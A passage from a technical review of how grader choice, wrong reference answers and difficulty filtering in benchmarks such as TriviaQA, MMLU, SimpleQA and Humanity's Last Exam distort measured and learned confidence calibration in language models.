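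The three graders that agreed best with human raters were two language-model graders and a version of ROUGE-L that checks only how much of the reference appears in the answer. Under these three, the order of the confidence measures was more stable, although AUROC still rose and fell. The mathematics predicts this pattern for errors that are mostly unrelated to confidence. (The third grader has its own weakness, since it would accept "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra".)

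Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing a convenient grader. They tested 14 confidence measures on TriviaQA and two reading-comprehension sets, and counted how often each one ranked among the top three. They did this first with an average over several language-model graders, then with whichever grader favoured the measure most. Six of the results are:

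| Confidence measure | In top three, average of graders | In top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and TokenSAR gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning. Although the confidences were the same in both columns, perplexity went from rarely ranking near the top to often doing so. Answer length ranked in the top three nearly a third of the time even with the language-model graders. That is better than Santilli and colleagues found, so its usefulness must depend partly on the models and questions.

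Some of the disagreement between graders came from a software problem. Widely used versions of ROUGE-2 and BLEU, which grade by word overlap, return zero if either text is shorter than two words for ROUGE-2 or four for BLEU. They would mark the answer "Canberra" wrong even when the reference is also "Canberra".

Language-model graders also vary. With a single grader, AUROC had a standard deviation of up to 0.04 across choices of model, prompt and random sample, or an uncertainty of about ±0.08. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately for each of several graders and averaging the results. Averaging over four graders halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten reduced it little further.

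They also derive a formula for labels flipped at random with probability p: measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p. With 5% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.86. That figure is too high for an accurate model, because the derivation assumes that answers marked right and answers marked wrong are equally likely to be mislabeled. If 90% of the answers are right, the formula of Menon and colleagues gives 0.77.

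### What a better grader cannot repair

Reference errors can favour one confidence measure over another, as length does. Suppose a question has two fair readings and the benchmark stores the answer to only one. A model that alternates between the readings has low agreement across its samples, and the grader marks it wrong whenever its main answer follows the other reading. The low agreement is then scored as correctly signalling a mistake, though the model made none, while a high stated confidence looks like overconfidence. Neither study tested for this.

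Santilli and colleagues' remedy does not work for false references. They judged graders by agreement with human raters, whom they had told to treat the reference as authoritative and ignore their own knowledge. High agreement with these raters shows that a grader compares texts well, but not whether the references are true.

Grading errors are also more common than false references. Wang, Cheng and colleagues found that string matching marked about 20% of right answers wrong on Natural Questions. Plainly false references seem to affect a few percent of TriviaQA. The changed rankings in the grader studies are therefore a poor guide to how much damage false references do. They are more useful as a warning that even a modest number of errors can favour one method if the errors correlate with some feature of the answer, such as its length.

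Averaging over several graders helps with some faulty items. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA items on which their graders disagreed most and found obvious faults in most of them. One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in the film *The Eagle Has Landed*. The reference is "Sutherland", but its aliases are names for the Scottish county. Another reference is "(Wild) at", presumably for "wild cat", and one question is only "A Tale of Two Cities?"

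Graders disagree when a reference is visibly garbled like this, and the average of their grades reflects the doubt. If the reference is clear but false, good graders all follow it, and their agreement makes the wrong label look especially reliable.

### MMLU and MMLU-Redux

For MMLU, the ideal comparison would score one model's option probabilities on the same questions, first with the original keys and then with corrected ones. No published study seems to have done this. The nearest substitute comes from Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, who propose a way to recalibrate a model without labels by using a second, better-calibrated model. They report results on both MMLU and MMLU-Redux for three open models, each in its base version and in a version tuned to follow instructions. These are the figures before any recalibration:

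| Model | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, Redux | ECE, MMLU | ECE, Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 79.7% | 82.5% | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 70.4% | 70.9% | 0.261 | 0.253 |
| Ministral-3-8B, tuned | 76.4% | 80.3% | 0.208 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 74.6% | 77.2% | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 64.4% | 65.4% | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| Ministral-3-8B, base | 72.6% | 75.7% | 0.056 | 0.053 |

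All three tuned models look 0.9 to 4.2 points less overconfident on MMLU-Redux than on MMLU. This may not be due to the corrections, because the two tests contain different mixtures of questions. MMLU-Redux has 100 questions from every subject, so professional law makes up less than 2% of it, compared with 11% of MMLU. If a model were 30 points less accurate on law than on everything else, the smaller share of law questions alone would raise its accuracy by 2.7 points.

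The name "MMLU-Redux" may also suggest more correction than was made, since Gema and colleagues left MMLU's keys in place. The *MMLU-Redux* page in the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation tool, nevertheless describes the set as having corrected answers. Kong and colleagues evaluated the models on all 5,700 questions, including the faulty ones. If they also used the stored keys, their scores contain no correction.

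The size of the changes also suggests that the mixture of questions contributed to them. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the false-gap formula predicts that fixing MMLU's wrong keys, an estimated 1.42% of the total, would reduce apparent overconfidence by about one point. Llama's change is close to that but within the margin of error, and Ministral's is four times as large.

Accuracy rose by about three points for the base Qwen and Ministral models, but their ECE hardly changed, which suggests that their confidence rose along with their accuracy. Easier questions would raise both, whereas correcting the key can't affect confidence because it changes the labels after the model has given its probabilities. The tuned models' results don't distinguish between these explanations. Those models averaged about 95% confidence or more on both sets, so any rise in accuracy would have lowered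 their ECE by nearly the same amount, whatever the cause.

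## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

Rescoring a model's answers tests only the measurement. To study how faulty labels affect training, researchers take labels they trust, make a known share of them wrong, train or recalibrate a model on the result, and test it on labels they left unchanged. They compare it with a model that learned from the original labels. The design depends on how good the "clean" labels are and on how the researchers make the errors, which most do by flipping labels at random.

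### A decision encoder trained on wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, ran the closest test so far of the underconfidence expected from the mathematics. They trained Laya, a model that takes a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability without generating text. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes Laya's training as reinforcement learning with a strictly proper score as the reward, so Laya should learn to predict its labels even when they are wrong.

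A language model wrote 2,818 training messages, each to fit a given answer. Khan and Misri kept a message only if the same model, shown the message without the answer, picked that answer. Another 1,065 messages from the same source formed the test set. Khan and Misri then replaced about 10%, 20% or 40% of the training answers with another option chosen at random. In another run, they replaced 20% with the option that clean models most often confused with the right one, so that questions about logging in, for example, got the label for password problems. They left the test answers unchanged.

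| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of four runs) | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20%, easily confused options | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

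With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy barely changed, although the data are consistent with a loss of up to 1.7 points. Mean confidence fell by 11 points, an effect that measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

ECE doesn't show the change either, because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The model trained on clean labels was overconfident by 6.6 points and the one trained on corrupted labels was underconfident by 4.6, which gives nearly the same ECE. If the gap changed linearly between these two runs, mean confidence would equal accuracy at about 6% wrong labels, and the corruption would seem to have improved calibration. A few percent of random errors do lower an overconfident model's confidence, as they should. But the size of the reduction depends on the error rate, not on how overconfident the model was, so it would match the needed correction only by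 luck.

The measured gaps also fit the theory fairly well. If Laya had been perfectly calibrated to its corrupted labels, the gaps would be about −8, −15 and −27 points for the three rates of random noise, according to the formula for wrong keys among several options (most of the questions have three). Each measured gap is two or three points closer to zero, so the models trained on noisy labels were still slightly overconfident relative to those labels, like the clean models.

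Replacing correct labels with easily confused options produced a smaller calibration gap than random errors at the same rate (−7.2 points against −12.3) because the model made more real mistakes. Mean confidence was almost the same in the two runs.

Khan and Misri ran each noise level only once. The fall in confidence is far too large and regular to be chance, but the comparison between the two kinds of error uses only one pair of runs. More seriously, Laya's training software adjusts the finished model's confidences by temperature scaling on a tenth of the training rows, and these rows contained the same share of wrong labels. The underconfidence may therefore come from the training, the adjustment or both. Repeating the adjustment on clean rows would have separated their effects.

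Even the clean labels may contain errors. A language model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test answers. Laya missed 40% of these items and 12% of the others, so some of its apparent mistakes are probably errors in the labels.

### Recalibrating on wrong labels

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, come closer to isolating the effect of wrong labels on recalibration. They used nine small tabular datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as tumour measurements and images of digits. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on corrupted labels. They then recalibrated it on a separate set of labels corrupted in the same way and tested it on clean ones. They flipped labels either at random or more often for positive cases, at noise rates from 10% to 40%.

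They compared their own method with three standard ones:

- **Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve that turns the classifier's scores into probabilities.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a staircase that may rise but never fall.
- **Beta calibration** fits a curve like Platt's that can take more shapes.

Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression all treat every label as equally reliable. Averaged over all the noisy conditions, the uncorrected forests had an ECE of 0.188. Platt scaling and beta calibration did not help, but isotonic regression lowered the ECE to 0.147. Isotonic regression fitted to clean labels lowered it to 0.057, so the difference of 0.09 is due to wrong recalibration labels alone.

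| Wrong labels | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, isotonic | ECE, LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 |

The isotonic regression results again resemble the prediction. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, a step function that fits the resulting labels exactly gives even perfectly classified cases a probability of only 90%.

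LWCal, short for loss-weighted calibration, also fits a staircase but gives less weight to labels that contradict the model. It sets each label's weight by comparing the log loss of that case with the median loss in the set and the typical deviation from that median. Suppose the median is 0.2 and the typical deviation is 0.15. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 95% and the label is "yes", the loss is 0.05 and the label gets a weight of about 0.66. If the label is "no", the loss is 3.0 and the weight drops to the minimum of 0.05, about a thirteenth as much.

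A confident mistake by the model looks exactly like a wrong label. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, 800 of them are right, and every label is accurate. With the weights from the example, the 800 right answers count for 528 and the 200 mistakes for 10, so LWCal would raise the confidence from 95% to 98%, although the true accuracy is 80%. Raising confidence probably suits forests that became too cautious after learning from flipped labels. Language models are usually overconfident, and for them the method could discard the mistakes that recalibration should correct.

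Because a large loss can also mean a hard case, Liu and colleagues let no weight fall below 0.05. On one artificial dataset with many weakly informative features, where the forest's own predictions were unreliable, LWCal raised the ECE from 0.146 to 0.166.

A second version, Gated-LWCal, moves back towards the uncorrected probabilities when more than 29% of the labels contradict the model, and uses only the uncorrected probabilities when more than 41% do. It had a slightly higher average ECE (0.122 against 0.113) but a lower log loss (0.396 against 0.409). On MMLU's virology questions, where strong models matched the original key only 55% to 60% of the time, this gate would leave the confidences almost unchanged. That would be right if the disagreements came from errors in the key. But it would also leave a model overconfident if the model really got 40% of the answers wrong.

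When a system uses confidence only to decide whether to answer, wrong labels can make it abstain too often. *IntroConformal* (2026) sets a confidence threshold for claims that an image-describing model makes, so that the measured risk of error stays below 10%. Flipping 5% of the labels used to set the threshold raised the abstention rate from 25% to 53.5%, and flipping 15% raised it to 77.1%. The true risk fell from 5.4% to less than 0.1%. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Random flips make good answers look risky, so the system becomes safer but much less useful. *IntroConformal* cautions that systematic label errors could instead make the threshold too lenient.

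*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports that its method for detecting false answers kept almost the same AUROC after the researchers flipped half of its calibration labels. Yes-or-no labels with half of them flipped at random contain no information, so the method's ranking must barely depend on them. We can therefore infer little from this result about how label errors affect methods that use labels to decide whether an answer deserves 70% or 90% confidence.

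### Reinforcement learning with wrong references

Researchers have run many more experiments on reinforcement learning with false rewards, but nearly all of them reward only correctness and measure only accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic grading and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of the studies, a model whose rewards were inverted for 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Errors that a model can learn to exploit are much worse and can make training collapse.

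*Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a small model on about 10,000 programming problems with a checker that randomly marked some right programs wrong and some wrong ones right. The model solved 20.8% of the test problems when trained with an accurate checker. When the two error rates added up to 0.7, it solved 16.0% if most errors were right programs marked wrong, and 14.6% if most were wrong programs marked right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also combines the two errors, at rates of 20% and 10%. Both papers report only how often the model succeeds.

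Errors in the reference answers themselves are closer to the problem in question-answering benchmarks. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, separated false references that a model never produces from those it does produce. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 800 mathematics problems. For some runs they replaced references with strings the model was unlikely to write, and for others with wrong answers it had just given. These are its average scores on six mathematics tests:

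| False references | Never produced by the model | Produced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The untrained model scored 24.8%. When no response matches the reference, all responses get a reward of zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so such errors mainly waste training data. This holds only for rewards based on correctness alone. Under RLCR, such references still lower the model's confidence, so these errors may harm calibration even though they seem fairly harmless for accuracy.

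Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some of the labels treated as wrong in earlier work were right. They rechecked a dataset of supposedly wrong answers written by a model and removed the 16.4% that were correct. These had been marked wrong because the original references omitted valid answers or the software failed to recognise equivalent ones. A model trained on the remaining, truly false references scored nine percentage points lower on the same kind of mathematics test than one trained on clean references. When only 10% of the references were false, the loss was 1.5 points.

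They also tested real human errors, using 600 examples from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. They found and corrected faults in 372 of the examples (62%) by hand. Five models trained on the corrected set were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the original set. Correcting faults should also improve accuracy on other benchmarks, but the fault rate here is many times higher than any plausible rate for TriviaQA.

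Zhu and Kang come closest to measuring confidence. When all the references were the model's own earlier mistakes, its entropy during training averaged 9% lower than with clean references. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it strongly prefers one. They interpret the drop as overconfidence. If they are right, predictable errors have the opposite effect to the random flips in Laya's training, since they make the model surer of false answers. But entropy does not show whether confidence matches accuracy, and Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on it to judge whether a training run is going well.

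An experiment that corrupts labels also needs a run with accurate rewards, because ordinary reinforcement learning makes models overconfident even without label errors. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised a model's mean confidence from about 0.88 to more than 0.98.

### The missing test of calibration rewards

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model with a calibration reward on realistic reference errors and then checked the model's confidence against clean answers. Laya uses a similar training method, but it only chooses among fixed options, and its label errors were artificial.

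The outcome is hard to predict from theory alone because the training algorithm can add its own error. Most of these experiments use GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same question and divides the difference by the spread of their rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines the effect of this calculation when the outcome is partly random. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the calculated learning signals favoured overconfident predictions, whether the reward was log loss or the Brier score. Label errors are also random outcomes for a model that cannot recognise faulty items. GRPO could therefore push the model's confidence above the ceiling of 1 − alpha, while the label errors lower it.

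Newer training methods do not remove the need for a test. Fan and colleagues train confidence towards a mixture of an answer's own label and the average label of eight responses to the same question. Averaging reduces the chance variation between responses, but a false reference can cause all eight to be marked wrong. Their method also makes the model learn more from answers whose labels contradict its confidence, on the grounds that these are the most informative. LWCal treats these same labels as the least reliable. Which approach is better depends on whether the model or the reference is wrong, which neither method can determine.

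The two versions of the BIRD examples would be a good starting point for the missing experiment. Researchers could train the same model on each version with a calibration reward and compare the two resulting models' confidences on a corrected test set.

### Random flips and real faults

Randomly flipping correctness labels affects calibration differently from errors in the reference answers. A symmetric flip is as likely to mark a wrong answer right as to mark a right answer wrong, so it raises the learned confidence in answers that are surely wrong and lowers it in answers that are surely right. A faulty reference seldom raises confidence in answers that are surely wrong.

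Flipping the rewards of individual responses also affects training differently from errors that affect a whole question. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, inverting the rewards of whole groups of responses lowered accuracy by less than two points at rates up to 15%, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A false reference affects every response to its question, so experiments that flip individual responses may overstate how much false references reduce accuracy. They may also understate the damage to calibration, because a model can learn which questions tend to have wrong labels but not which responses will be flipped at random.

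Real errors also tend to be plausible alternatives. In Khan and Misri's test, when the second labeller disagreed with a multiple-choice answer, it chose the easily confused option in 16 of 33 cases (48%), whereas choosing at random among the wrong options would give about 27%. With so few cases this is only a tendency, but it matters because confusable errors lowered Laya's accuracy more than twice as much as random ones did.

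Above all, real faults cluster by subject and type of question. Take again the model that answers 1,000 questions correctly when 50 of the references are false. Suppose this time that it can recognise the subject of a question but not whether its reference is false. These are the confidences it should learn under a proper scoring rule:

| | Faults spread evenly | All 50 faults in one subject of 100 questions |
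|---|---|---|
| Learned confidence | 95% everywhere | 50% in that subject, 100% elsewhere |
| ECE on true labels | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Brier score on true labels | 0.0025 | 0.025 |

Clustering the errors makes the Brier score ten times worse and leaves the model underconfident by 50 points in one subject, but the overall ECE stays the same and so would not reveal the problem. Random flips cannot produce this pattern. A third of MMLU's virology questions have a wrong reference answer, which is close to the clustered case.

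## Whether SimpleQA and other curated sets avoid the problem

Faulty items are easier to keep out of a benchmark than to correct for later. Some teams have rechecked old sets question by question, as with MMLU-Redux and the "platinum" benchmarks. Others have written new sets under stricter rules, the best known being SimpleQA. Its rules keep out most outdated, ambiguous and false answers. But its makers also kept only questions that models got wrong, and questions with false reference answers pass that filter more easily than sound ones.

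### The rules behind SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues wanted every question to have one indisputable answer that would never change. OpenAI's annotators could not ask just where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so they had to specify the city or the company. They also had to name a season when asking who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*. Every question had to be answerable as of the end of 2023.

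ChatGPT classifiers screened the drafts for missing units, multiple answers and answers that change over time, and trainers revised those that failed. The second trainer answered each question independently, and the two trainers' answers had to match. Wei and colleagues dropped questions that the second trainer judged not to have a single, lasting answer. They also required sources from at least two websites.

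These checks should work well against ambiguity and outdated answers, which cause many of the problems in Natural Questions. They are weaker when the sources are wrong, because two trainers looking up the same fact often consult the same page. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

The last rule concerned difficulty and required at least one of four model replies to be wrong. The trainer who wrote the question graded the replies, which came mostly from versions of GPT-4.

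### What the 3% estimate can miss

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) estimates the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. A third trainer disagreed with 5.6% of 1,000 sampled reference answers, and half of these disagreements revealed real faults. Given 28 faults in a sample of 1,000, the true rate could be between about 1.9% and 4% from sampling error alone.

Most of the 28 were not plainly false answers. Some questions asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by driving or flying. Another asked about an exhibition that had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015.

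This method finds a fault only when the third trainer disagrees with the first two. Suppose a question has two equally good answers and each trainer picks one at random. If the first two agree, the question stays in the set, and the third disagrees only half the time. If all 28 faults found were of this kind, the sample would contain about 56, or 5.6%. The method would never detect a false answer that all three trainers copied from the same page. The 3% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

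### OpenAI's calibration results

In one of two calibration tests on SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues sorted the answers of four OpenAI models into 15 intervals by stated confidence. For all four models, stated confidence was consistently higher than accuracy. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview better than o1-mini.

Faulty items cannot explain the overconfidence measured on SimpleQA. The models' stated confidences were far above their measured accuracies. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly, so if 3% of the items were faulty, they would add only about one point to the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

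In the second test, the researchers asked each question 100 times and measured confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer. o1-preview was roughly calibrated. But they grouped replies by string match, which treats "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" as different answers. Nearly a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, so the test probably understates how often a model gives the same answer, which could hide some overconfidence.

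### SimpleQA Verified, stage by stage

Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions and tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score as they did so. F1 here is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempts. Gemini attempts almost every question, so its F1 is close to its accuracy on all questions.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
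|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Similar questions removed, in two rounds | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Sources that restrict AI crawlers removed | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Topics and answer types balanced | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Conflicting sources removed, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Conflicting sources removed, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
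| Numeric answers rewritten with ranges | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Easiest questions removed | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The cuts down to 1,218 questions have little to do with wrong answers. SimpleQA had, for example, 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because trainers found such questions quick to write. These cuts hardly changed the score.

Haas and colleagues then looked for conflicting sources, using the original links and several models with web search. They removed questions with non-numeric answers if the question was clearly ambiguous or its sources supported more than one answer, and corrected the reference where they could. They removed questions with numeric answers unless every source was within 5% of the reference.

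These two steps removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 11.9%. That is about four times OpenAI's estimate of the fault rate, but the two figures measure different things. The steps removed a question with a correct reference if one website gave a different number, and kept a question with a false reference if the researchers could correct it. The 1,218 questions were also no longer a random sample of SimpleQA, since the earlier stages had favoured difficult questions.

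Gemini's F1 scores imply about 658 right answers before the two steps and 606 after, so it had matched the reference on about 52 of the 145 questions the researchers removed. That is 36%, compared with 56.5% on the questions they kept. Corrected references could make the true rate for the removed questions somewhat higher. A match rate of 36% would be surprising if every removed reference had been false, so many of these questions probably had a defensible reference.

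### Ranges for numbers and a new grader prompt

OpenAI's original instructions to the grader required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with a range written into each reference. Small counts still need an exact match, medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones get about 5%. For instance, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

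This step removed no questions but raised Gemini's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4, or about 20 more right answers. If the new labels are correct, the old rule had marked about 3% of Gemini's right answers wrong. Across source reconciliation and rewriting, the score rose from 54.0 to 58.4, so a model whose average confidence stayed the same would look 4.4 points less overconfident.

The accepted ranges can also distort measured calibration. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader accepts any figure between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. A model that answers 2,100,000 may rightly give a low probability that this is the exact number. The grader marks the answer correct because it falls within the range, so the model looks underconfident even though its probability was for the exact number.

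Haas and colleagues looked for other weaknesses in the grader by having it grade each response ten times with high randomness and reading the responses whose grades varied most. They then made two main changes to its instructions. The grader now ignores information beyond the direct answer, and it counts a reply as not attempted if the reply lists several candidates without settling on one. Such replies probably have low confidence, so if a researcher computes calibration only from attempted answers, the second change leaves fewer answers in the low-confidence rows of the reliability table.

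The grader also varies in practice. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for a widely used collection of test software, lists GPT-4o as the default grader for the original set and GPT-4.1 for the verified one. Both graders run with some randomness, so the same answer can get a different label if graded again. In one replication, GPT-5 nano scored 10.8% on the verified set, compared with 10.2% in the paper by Haas and colleagues.

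### Current results on the verified set

Haas and colleagues report how often models attempt questions and how often they answer correctly, but not their calibration error. Calibration error measured only on attempted answers would not reflect how often a model declines to answer. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and got 55.9% of those right, while Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and got 54.1% of those right. If both had stated 75% confidence in every attempted answer, they would look almost equally overconfident, even though Claude had declined nearly two thirds of the questions.

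The research group Epoch AI, which now runs Haas and colleagues' benchmark on new models, changed its method in August 2026 for this reason. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Epoch now tells models that wrong guesses carry no penalty, and the average refusal rate has fallen from 15% to under 1%. Epoch reports only accuracy, so its scores do not show how well calibrated newer models are.

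Epoch also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct saw the questions during training. If so, the model could repeat even wrong reference answers with high confidence and look well calibrated.

### Why difficult questions are more often faulty

As with the mathematics problems used to train RLCR, selecting questions that models fail raises the share with false reference answers. Suppose 10 questions in a pool of 1,000 have false references. Models that answer those 10 correctly are marked wrong, so all 10 pass a difficulty filter. If 30% of the 990 sound questions also pass, the selected set has 307 questions. Filtering alone has then raised the share of faulty questions from 1% to 3.3%.

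SimpleQA required each question to draw at least one reply marked wrong out of four. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and its replies are independent, a question whose reference answer is correct passes this filter 34% of the time. If the trainer's answer is false, every correct reply is marked wrong, so the question nearly always passes.

The second trainer removes many of the questions with false reference answers, but those that remain still make up a larger share of the set than they would without the difficulty rule. Suppose trainers draft 1,000 questions, 50 of them with false answers, and the difficulty rule keeps all 50 and 30% of the rest. If the second trainer catches 45 of the 50, five false references remain among 290 questions, or 1.7%. Without the difficulty rule, the same five would be among 955 questions, or 0.5%.

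Haas and colleagues favoured difficult questions when removing similar questions, balancing topics and choosing among questions that shared a source page. In the last case, they picked a question on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all marked wrong, if there was one. If a page has three questions, one with a wrong reference answer, and the models know all three correct answers, a random choice keeps the faulty question a third of the time, while this rule always keeps it because it is the only one the models are marked wrong on.

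Based on the table of stages, a fault rate of 3% in SimpleQA would have grown to at most about 7.4% by the time Haas and colleagues compared sources, even if every faulty item had survived each of these choices. This assumes that dropping restricted websites affected faulty and sound items equally. They removed 11.9%, so either many of the removed questions were sound or the 3% was too low. A true rate of 5.6%, as in the example of questions with two good answers, could have grown to nearly 14%.

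The source checks came after these stages, so they could remove many of the faults that the earlier choices had made more common. Only the final difficulty filter came later, and it dropped just 73 of the 1,073 questions, each of which all the leading models had answered correctly. If 11 of the 1,073 were faulty, all 11 would probably survive the filter, and their share would rise from 1.0% to 1.1%.

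Models with search tools reach nearly perfect scores on the finished set, which suggests that few of its references contradict what is on the web. However, Haas and colleagues used similar models to check the references, so some of this agreement results from that checking.

### A smaller false gap, with an exception

Hard questions have one advantage for measuring calibration. Alpha affects only right answers, so the fewer of these a model gives, the less damage alpha does. Here is a calibrated model with an alpha of 3%, a beta of 0 and a true AUROC of 0.90, on a hard set and an easy one:

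| | Right on 50% | Right on 95% |
|---|---|---|
| False gap in ECE | 1.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Truly right, of the answers marked wrong | 3% | 36% |
| Measured AUROC | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The best models of 2025 answered about half of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, so AUROC in particular should be much more reliable there than on TriviaQA.

The exception concerns alpha, which can exceed the share of faulty questions. Sound questions pass a difficulty filter because models get them wrong, but faulty ones can pass even when they are easy, because the true answer is marked wrong. A model may therefore know the true answer more often on the faulty questions than on the rest. In a set of 1,000 questions with 33 faulty ones, a model might know the true answer to 30 of the faulty questions and half of the others. Alpha is then 5.8%, nearly twice the share of faulty questions, and the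 false gap is 3 points.

The model would also tend to be highly confident in these 30 answers. If it states 95% confidence on 200 answers and all 30 are among them, the measured accuracy in that row falls from 95% to 80%. The overall ECE would still look acceptable, but the row that matters most to a user would falsely show serious overconfidence.

### What hard questions cannot show

Filtering questions by difficulty distorts measured calibration even when every label is correct. A model that answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated. If a filter keeps the 100 questions the model got wrong and only 200 of the others, its accuracy on the remaining 300 is 67%, and it looks overconfident by 23 points.

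The trainers used GPT-4 models to select SimpleQA's questions, which probably exaggerated the overconfidence that Wei and colleagues found in GPT-4o. The effect should be smaller for models from other companies, although the same facts tend to be difficult for different models.

The scores on SimpleQA Verified are consistent with such an effect. On average, models scored about the same on it as on the original set, but only three of the 13 models tested had a statistically significant drop in F1. GPT-4o, which was used to help select the questions, dropped 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, close relatives of another model used for selection, dropped 4.0 and 4.4 points. The score of o4-mini rose by 2.9 points.

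Recalibrating a model on such a set would distort its confidence in ordinary use. In the example, the correction would lower a confidence of 90% to 67%, and the model would be underconfident by 23 points on the original mixture of questions.

SimpleQA also tests only a model's uncertainty about whether it remembers a particular obscure fact. Wei and colleagues do not know whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones, and it is also unclear whether calibration does. A model could be well calibrated about Colombian municipalities but badly calibrated about a proof or a diagnosis. Because SimpleQA excludes ambiguous questions, it also doesn't test whether a model lowers its confidence when a user asks one.

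### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) took difficulty filtering much further. The benchmark (HLE), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. It is relevant here because its organisers publish a calibration error next to nearly every accuracy score.

Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes how submitted questions were filtered. A free-response question passed only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if the models did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed and went to human reviewers. If 3% of the submissions had wrong reference answers and all of these passed, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000.

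The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but Phan and colleagues did not ask them to check a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. The organisers offered the public rewards for reporting errors until March 2025. They then removed questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, if a person confirmed that the answer was easy to find. This step again leaves in questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that finds the true answer by searching will not match the reference.

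The calibration figure is a root-mean-square version of ECE, based on the confidence that models state with their answers. It is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count more. The first models tested had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10%. Scale Labs takes this as strong evidence that the models make things up.

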